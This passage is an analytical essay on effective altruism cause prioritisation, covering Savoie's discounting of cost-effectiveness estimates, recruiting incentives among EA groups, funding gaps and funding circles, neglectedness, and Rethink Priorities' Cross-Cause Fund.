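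The discount also needs a justification. In *Ambitious Impact's cost-effectiveness estimates suggest the best interventions in animal welfare are…* (2024), Grilo objected that large cuts make sense only for someone who already strongly believes that animal work is much less cost-effective. The standard method averages the earlier belief and the new estimate, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain, so the result has to lie between the two. To get from 462 down to 0.46, a person must have started out believing that cage-free campaigns do less than half as much good per dollar as GiveWell's charities, and must have been far more certain of that than of the new estimate.

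Savoie could reply that he is correcting for error, because rough estimates tend to shrink as evidence comes in. That seems reasonable, but his comment gave no data showing that thousandfold errors are common. Likewise, in his 2025 answer about "true" expected value, he explains why he cuts an estimate but not by how much.

His position looks better on AIM's own figures. Grilo collected the estimates behind AIM's recommendations up to 2024 and lowered the animal ones using Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges. Animal welfare still came out ahead by a factor of 2 to 48.7, depending on the statistic, and the ratio between the medians was 18. Savoie's smaller discount, a tenfold cut, reduces that ratio to 1.8 and the largest one to 4.9. With ratios this small, the invented incubator would still do best to divide its launches between the causes.

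Grilo's later work also illustrates how easily such rankings become unsettled. In December 2024 Grilo was asking whether GiveWell's grants had done harm by increasing factory farming. By August 2025 Grilo had added ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes, whose numbers in the soil depend on how people use land. The new question was the title of the post, *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way of increasing animal welfare?*

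### Does the argument extend to AI risk?

All the comparisons Savoie worked through concern people and animals alive now. Longtermists claim much larger differences. Suppose the project in the earlier example, which cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million and is worth ten million lives in expectation, costs €10 million. A questioner in Savoie's 2025 session put the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at about €5,500, so the same money spent on nets would save about 1,800 people. The extinction project would be about 5,500 times as good, and still 5.5 times as good after a thousandfold discount.

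If only the eight billion people alive today count, the project saves 8,000 lives in expectation, 4.4 times as many as the nets. On those numbers, AI safety could be one of Savoie's five causes without displacing the other four. So whether his argument extends to AI depends heavily on how much weight the far future gets, and on whether anyone can show that a project reduces the risk by even one in a million.

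Savoie's method limits the effect of very large expected values. He told Clearer Thinking that he would use expected value as one tool among several, alongside expert opinion and a model that scores several factors without multiplying them together. He would then look for options that seem good on at least 80% of the tools. A very high expected value would therefore count as a good result on only one tool, however high it was. A longtermist can fairly object that this rule would also ignore the size of the stakes when the estimate was right.

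Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, argued in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments* (2025) that rankings across causes depend on philosophical judgements backed by weak evidence. Davis concluded that nobody should be confident that preventing global catastrophes, helping animals or fighting poverty is best.

Davis tested this with a computer model of a moral parliament. The model had nine projects, three for each cause. Davis gave a range of ethical theories equal credence in some runs and uneven credence in others. The method for combining the theories into a decision changed the results most. With the same beliefs and facts, different methods could give at least 75% of the resources to any one of the three causes. Adding a tenth project, on less cruel pest control, radically changed the allocation under one voting method.

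This supports Savoie's modesty about rankings, but it does not by itself show that the movement should back several causes. One method that Davis discussed multiplies the value an option has under each theory by the chance that the theory is true. Suppose someone gives a theory 10% credence, and gives 0.1% to a version of it that multiplies all the stakes by 100,000. The unlikely version then counts a thousand times as much as the ordinary one. A longtermist cause can rank first in a similar way, because a small probability is multiplied by a vast payoff. Someone who uses this method can be very uncertain and still put everything into one cause. Davis took the uncertainty as evidence for diversifying, but left the full case for another occasion and accepted that strong enough factual beliefs could still favour a single cause.

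In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill proposed adding several causes at once, including the character of AI systems and the governance of space. He thought the movement would do more good by spreading people and money more widely across such areas, because AI safety already had a strong supply of recruits and the newer areas had almost none. His reasoning resembles Savoie's comparison of the first charity in a new field with the tenth in an old one, though most of MacAskill's new fields concern AI.

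MacAskill also worried that a movement could call itself "principles-first" while still favoring the causes it has always had. A fixed top five would carry the same danger, because the listed causes would gain staff and donors with reasons to keep them on the list. Savoie's plan needs a way to remove causes as well as add them, which his post does not provide.

MacAskill did not think that being open to new causes requires an even split among them. His example was the start-up incubator Y Combinator, which accepts companies from any sector. He estimated that roughly 90% of its companies work on AI, because that is where Y Combinator expects the most revenue.

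## How should people and money be shared among causes?

A movement that supports several causes still has to decide who works on each one and who funds it. Savoie's posts on the subject cover how groups recruit and how donors compare projects.

### Recruiting for one cause

In *Effective altruism organizations should avoid using "polarizing techniques"* (June 2023), Savoie used his own organisation in a hypothetical example of what to avoid. At a party, he meets a talented person who wants a career that does good but has never heard of EA. He pushes charity founding so hard that the person, who doesn't want to start a charity, loses interest in EA altogether. He wrote that this happens with donors as well as with careers, and most often over which cause to support.

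The temptation comes from what groups measure. AIM judged itself by how many great charities it started. If Savoie had sent the person to Probably Good, a careers adviser, and they had gone into policy, that would not have counted towards his organisation's results.

An invented example shows why this is hard to stop. Five groups, each with its own cause, each meet 100 promising newcomers. A group that explains all the options recruits 10 of them and refers five to each of the other four groups. A group that sells hard recruits 12 and puts the other 88 off the movement.

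| What the groups do | Own recruits | Referrals received | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five refer people | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| One sells hard, the others refer | 12 | 20 | 32 for the one selling hard |
| All five sell hard | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Each group gains two people by selling hard, whatever the others do, but all five are worse off when they all do it. Savoie said "Defecting begets defection", using the game theory term for profiting from other people's cooperation. He said he would feel much more pressure to hard-sell charity founding if everyone else were hard-selling their own preferred careers.

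He described other harms too. People who feel badly treated tell their friends, some of whom might have suited the group very well. Many people work on one cause for years before moving to another, so a group may be driving away people who would have joined it later. The movement may also gain an active critic, or lose someone whose skills turn out to be scarce a few years later.

The argument depends on how many people a hard sell drives away and how much the causes differ in value. Savoie gave no count of the people driven away. In the invented example, a group that sells hard gains two extra recruits and loses the movement 20 referrals. Selling hard would still do more good overall if each recruit did more than ten times as much good as a person working on another cause. Savoie conceded that someone who thought founding charities was many times more important than policy might see a reason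 to push quite hard, but he said that doing so would still hurt his own organisation in the long run.

Savoie said AIM has applicants compare founding a charity with their other career options before they launch one. Staff sometimes advise people they have already accepted to do something else. They also introduce strong applicants to employers in other causes, and donors to philanthropists who share their interest in areas AIM doesn't work on. Savoie thought other groups could easily copy these practices.

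One commenter, Max Dalton, agreed but preferred a more positive wording, that you should point people who are a poor fit for your approach to a group that suits them better. Savoie wanted something stronger. He thought you should be careful how far you push a large donor even when they are a good fit for your field. Dalton's rule doesn't cover people who fit well, and they are the ones a group is most tempted to push. Savoie also didn't want anyone to treat talented people as second-class or unintelligent for holding a different view.

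### What the Centre counted

The most serious exchange under the post was about money for local groups, which Savoie had already complained about in 2018. A community builder paid by the Centre for Effective Altruism had recently told Linda Linsefors, who works in AI safety, that their continued funding depended on how many people they steered towards longtermist careers. Linsefors thought this was bad if true, and valued EA being about more than preventing extinction.

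Rob Gledhill, who ran the Centre's groups team, replied that the team and its funders did care about career changes, but not only about those. The team also valued new institutions and partnerships, and whether groups were welcoming. It had chosen to promote EA's principles rather than an explicitly longtermist programme. This rebuts the idea that only career changes count, but Gledhill didn't address Linsefors's question about whether longtermist careers count for more than others.

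Another commenter, Miri, had heard similar stories from several people, including community builders, and asked more specifically how the team would value one person going to work for a top GiveWell charity compared with one going to a top AI charity. Gledhill instead compared direct work with donating, saying that the team usually valued direct work more unless the donations were large. He added that people's impact varied a great deal, and that the judgements were too sensitive and qualitative to explain in full. When Miri pressed the point, Gledhill said that the team had no fixed exchange rate between types of job, though perhaps it should. It did have rules of thumb for comparing results, and he promised to be more open about them. Savoie suggested a template that might let the team explain its reasoning without revealing confidential details.

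The Centre confirmed that career changes mattered to its funding decisions but denied having a formula. Nobody established whether an AI job earned a community builder more credit than a global health job, or whether the original story was accurate. Even a rule of thumb could produce the behaviour Savoie described, because community builders who believe their salary depends on longtermist recruits will look for them.

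A commenter called Jason argued that community builders should at least disclose any such target. He imagined a military recruiter who offers advice on every branch of the forces but secretly gets credit only for people who join the navy. Jason would feel misled if that recruiter pitched the navy to him, but not if the recruiter got credit for recruits to any branch. Disclosure would help newcomers judge the advice, but the recruiter would still have the same incentive.

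### Young people and new people

Savoie has also objected to recruiting people under 20. In a short Forum post, he said this outreach always made him cringe because it felt like targeting the naive, which he thought a movement with good ideas shouldn't need to do. He also said that teenagers are years away from having much impact, and that many will lose interest before then.

He acknowledged that his own history counted against his view, since he discovered EA in his early twenties and would have benefited from hearing about it as a teenager. But he thought he would have found it through outreach aimed at adults, such as TED Talks, or on internet forums where nobody knew his age.

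A reader called Jamie reacted badly to the post, and Savoie apologised. Savoie agreed that the subject needed a fuller list of pros and cons, but said that AIM had tended to decide against outreach to young people when it considered the question in more depth. He thought people underestimated how often young recruits' values change and how much outreach to them affects other parts of the movement. He gave no figures for either, so the post is best read as an experienced recruiter's judgement.

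He was more enthusiastic about organisations that bring in people who would otherwise never have worked on these problems, in contrast to those that hire people already in the movement or put people off it. His example was Founders Pledge, which encourages entrepreneurs to give to charity. He had often seen its staff move on to valuable jobs they might never have considered without it. Organisations usually don't count this benefit in their own results, just as they don't count referrals to other causes.

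### Funding gaps by cause and size

Savoie thinks people talk too broadly about money as well. In *We need more nuance regarding funding gaps*, written before FTX collapsed, he criticised statements such as "EA has a funding gap". He wanted people to specify the cause, the size of the organisation, and how many funders with different views were active in the field.

His main example was global poverty. GiveWell typically looks for charities that can use $10 million or more a year, because assessing ten charities that can each use $1 million takes ten times as long. That makes sense for GiveWell, but other donors may assume that GiveWell would already have funded any good poverty charity, and so turn down one that GiveWell ruled out only because it was small.

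Animal welfare had much less money in total, but the money was spread more evenly. The Animal Welfare Fund could support a small group until it was big enough for Open Philanthropy to fund. Savoie said that AIM's largest charities tended to be in global poverty, but that far more of its poverty charities than its animal charities struggled in their early years.

The number of funders matters because even people with the same principles disagree. Savoie thought ten funders with $1 million a year each would almost certainly make different grants from one funder with $10 million. With only one large funder, a field can go without money by accident. For example, Open Philanthropy might decide that two fields deserve support but find a programme officer for only one.

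Savoie's table rated funding from "limited" to "very strong" for each cause and size of organisation, and estimated the number of distinct funders. More than half a dozen people, many of them funders, had commented on the numbers, but some readers still questioned the ratings. One couldn't tell whether "strong" meant a lot of money, or a lot of money relative to the number of good projects. Another thought the entries for biosecurity looked very wrong, since several large funders were keen to support it and lacked only good proposals. A third suggested stating the standard projects must meet, because there might be little unmet need among projects 20 times as good as giving people cash, and a great deal among those five times as good.

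The best objection came from a commenter who argued that such gaps shouldn't last, because a large funder would notice and fill any gap that a simple table could reveal. The commenter later withdrew the objection, saying that gaps had become much more persistent because the big funders no longer compared cost-effectiveness as comprehensively. That makes Savoie's approach more useful now than when he proposed it, though his ratings are out of date. He has since said that large-scale funding is in a worse state for animal welfare than for global health.

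### What a large budget should buy

In *Expectations Scale with Scale* (2024), Savoie noted that people had compared the research output of two organisations without knowing either one's budget or staff numbers. He argued that they should expect about ten times as much from 20 people with $1.5 million as from two people with $150,000.

Savoie suggested that donors compare each funding request with what else the money could buy. An AIM charity starts with a grant of about $150,000, so a donor considering a $450,000 proposal should compare it with starting three new charities. This applies even if the donor covers only part of the cost, because the rest usually comes from people who fund similar work.

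Laing doubted that economies of scale apply to charities, since growth usually brings middle managers, higher salaries and a drift from the original mission. Savoie largely agreed. He thought AIM's charities were more cost-effective in years three to five than in their first two, but he had few examples of charities that kept improving after that, or once their budgets had passed $1–3 million.

Filip Murar pointed out that some charities have to spend heavily before they achieve anything. A campaign for tobacco taxes may have no results for years and then change a law. Savoie's rule works badly for such a charity in any single year, so a donor would have to compare total spending with total results over a longer period. Gemma, who wanted donors to make more use of accounting ratios, worried about lean charities that depend on a handful of staff. Gemma thought some of them should raise more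 than they need and keep reserves.

When Vaidehi Agarwalla asked who was making this mistake, Savoie answered, "Mostly in EA meta". The mistake is easiest to make there because recruitment and research organisations have no obvious unit of output, such as a bednet, to divide their budgets by. The same problem makes the rule less useful for choosing between causes, since a donor who knows that a proposal costs as much as three new charities still doesn't know how to compare a research paper with a shrimp campaign.

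### Funding circles and the price of a founder

AIM has helped to set up funding circles for mental health, global health, animals and EA meta. In a circle, donors interested in the same field share information about applicants but decide separately what to fund. Circles appeal to Savoie because he worries about depending on one large funder, where a single programme officer's taste or an unfilled post can leave a good charity with no other funder to approach. A circle gives the charity several chances of being funded.

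More funders also mean more work for a charity. Savoie thought that some funders might take ten times as much of its time as others. He suggested that for an organisation with a budget below $1 million, it might be better to know that other funders would give if necessary than to raise money from all of them. A funding circle that issues one call for proposals should reduce this work. The circles have been active, and the one for EA meta had completed four rounds by spring 2025, but that doesn't show whether they choose better grants than a programme officer would.

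Savoie described circles as a possible solution to a shortage of money for charities past their first year. When Grilo asked how AIM valued a founder compared with a donor, Savoie said it might cost AIM $150,000 to get a charity started and another $150,000 for its first grant. The charity may then need $300,000 a year for three more years, which adds another $900,000. AIM had responded to the shortage by moving staff time from outreach and research to finding this money, and had become more likely to discourage less promising founders, such as those without a partner.

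Savoie roughly estimated that one additional founder is worth about as much as a donor who gives $1 million a year to AIM's charities or others at that middle stage. He thought the figure might be half that for animal welfare or mental health, twice that for global health, and four times that for EA meta. A founder in the top third would be worth twice as much as an average one.

A high figure means that a founder is hard to replace with money. Savoie didn't explain why the causes differ, but the low figure for animals fits his view that large-scale funding is scarcer there than in global health. On these numbers, someone who could either found an average charity or give away $600,000 a year should donate if their field is animals, but start the charity if it is global health. Very few people can give that much, so by this estimate, most capable founders should start a charity. The estimate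 is one person's guess, made in a comment, about a type of career his own organisation promotes.

### Neglected compared with what?

Effective altruists often favour causes that receive little money because they think the best opportunities there are still available. *Everything is neglected* (2026) argues that most claims that a cause is neglected are useless to a donor. Stopping climate change might take $9.2 trillion a year, and the world spends $15 billion, but nearly every charitable cause has far less than it needs. Comparing a cause with a better-funded one proves just as little, since Americans also spend $15 billion a year on ice cream.

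Savoie sets such comparisons aside because charitable giving has stayed at around 2% of income for decades, so a dollar raised by one charity has usually been taken from another. The comparison that matters is with the project that would otherwise have received the money. Someone choosing between two kinds of climate work can usefully ask whether food systems get less money than clean energy. However, the 2% figure covers all giving, and the budget of a small movement like EA can change much faster when one of its donors gets richer.

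As a shortcut, he also suggested looking at whoever is at the edge of your moral concern. If you care about people abroad as well as at home, those abroad are probably more neglected. If you care about animals, the unpopular ones are probably more neglected. For Savoie, shrimp are at that edge.

One reader warned that groups may be at the edge for different reasons. If donors are unsure whether shrimp can feel anything, funding research may be better than funding a campaign. Another reader estimated that one shrimp welfare programme had been somewhere between 0.00167 and 1,670 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, depending on how strongly an animal's capacity for welfare rises with its number of neurons. Knowing that few people fund shrimp work hardly helps when the estimates span a millionfold range. Other readers pointed out that a cause like world peace may be neglected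 because nobody knows how to make progress, and that GiveWell achieved a great deal in a crowded field by doing something new. Savoie agreed that neglectedness shouldn't be the only test and that donors also need to consider evidence, tractability and cost-effectiveness.

### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities (2026) has tried to compare causes explicitly. Its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in May 2026, pools donations and divides them among eight other funds, which cover global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The organisation calculated that only 2% of EA's prioritisation effort in 2025 went into comparing options across causes.

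Its researchers first estimate how much good an additional dollar does in each fund, and how quickly that declines as the fund grows. They then score the funds under 14 worldviews. Each worldview sets how much animals and the far future count and how much to avoid risk, and converts every result into years of human life. The researchers then divide an assumed $200 million using each of nine methods for settling disagreements between the worldviews. Each method allocates $2 million at a time, lowering a fund's score as it receives more. The final split is an average of the nine results, weighted by the researchers' confidence in each method.

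At launch, animal welfare received 46%. In *Frequently asked questions*, Rethink Priorities attributes this large share to the number of animals, the low cost of helping them and effects that are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. It also warns that small changes in the value given to invertebrates can shift the animal share substantially. The money for catastrophic risks is divided among AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons with less confidence, according to the fund's website.

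Chris Leong doubted that so much should go to animals when AI might soon transform the world and make today's charities irrelevant. Davis replied that the model already cut the value of work outside AI by 40%, a figure based on informally asking several people and on personal judgement. Raising the cut to 90% would barely change the share for animals and would not give AI much more, because some worldviews avoid long shots and because each fund's returns diminish as it receives more money.

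Laing worried about who was making these choices. Most of the researchers Laing could identify had backgrounds in animal welfare or catastrophic risk, and a model like this requires perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions. Davis answered that the project's leader had started out in global health, that no EA organisation was unbiased, and that critics could inspect the published assumptions and challenge them. Publishing the assumptions makes it easier to find a bad number, but it helps less with finding what the researchers left out, such as the indirect effects of each programme. Laing was also right that the makeup of the team matters more when no other group is doing the same work.

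Savoie and Rethink Priorities handle disagreement between donors differently. In a funding circle, people who disagree make their own grants without having to quantify the value of a chicken, but the total for each cause depends on which donors join. The Cross-Cause Fund makes the trade-offs visible and applies them consistently, but one team chooses the worldviews and decides how much each one counts. Savoie has said that he would always choose a simple scoring of several factors over a cost-effectiveness analysis if each took under five hours, because errors do more damage in a cost-effectiveness analysis. He found the choice much less clear at 50 hours, and Rethink Priorities has spent years on its model.

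The fund is still small. Webster reported in *Cross-Cause Fund* that its first round distributed a little over $700,000, less than one of the model's $2 million steps. The fund also gives only to established funds that can absorb large sums, so it reaches the small charities Savoie worries about only if those funds support them. Rethink Priorities intends to vet AIM's funding circles for inclusion, which would let the fund's donors support such charities through the circles.
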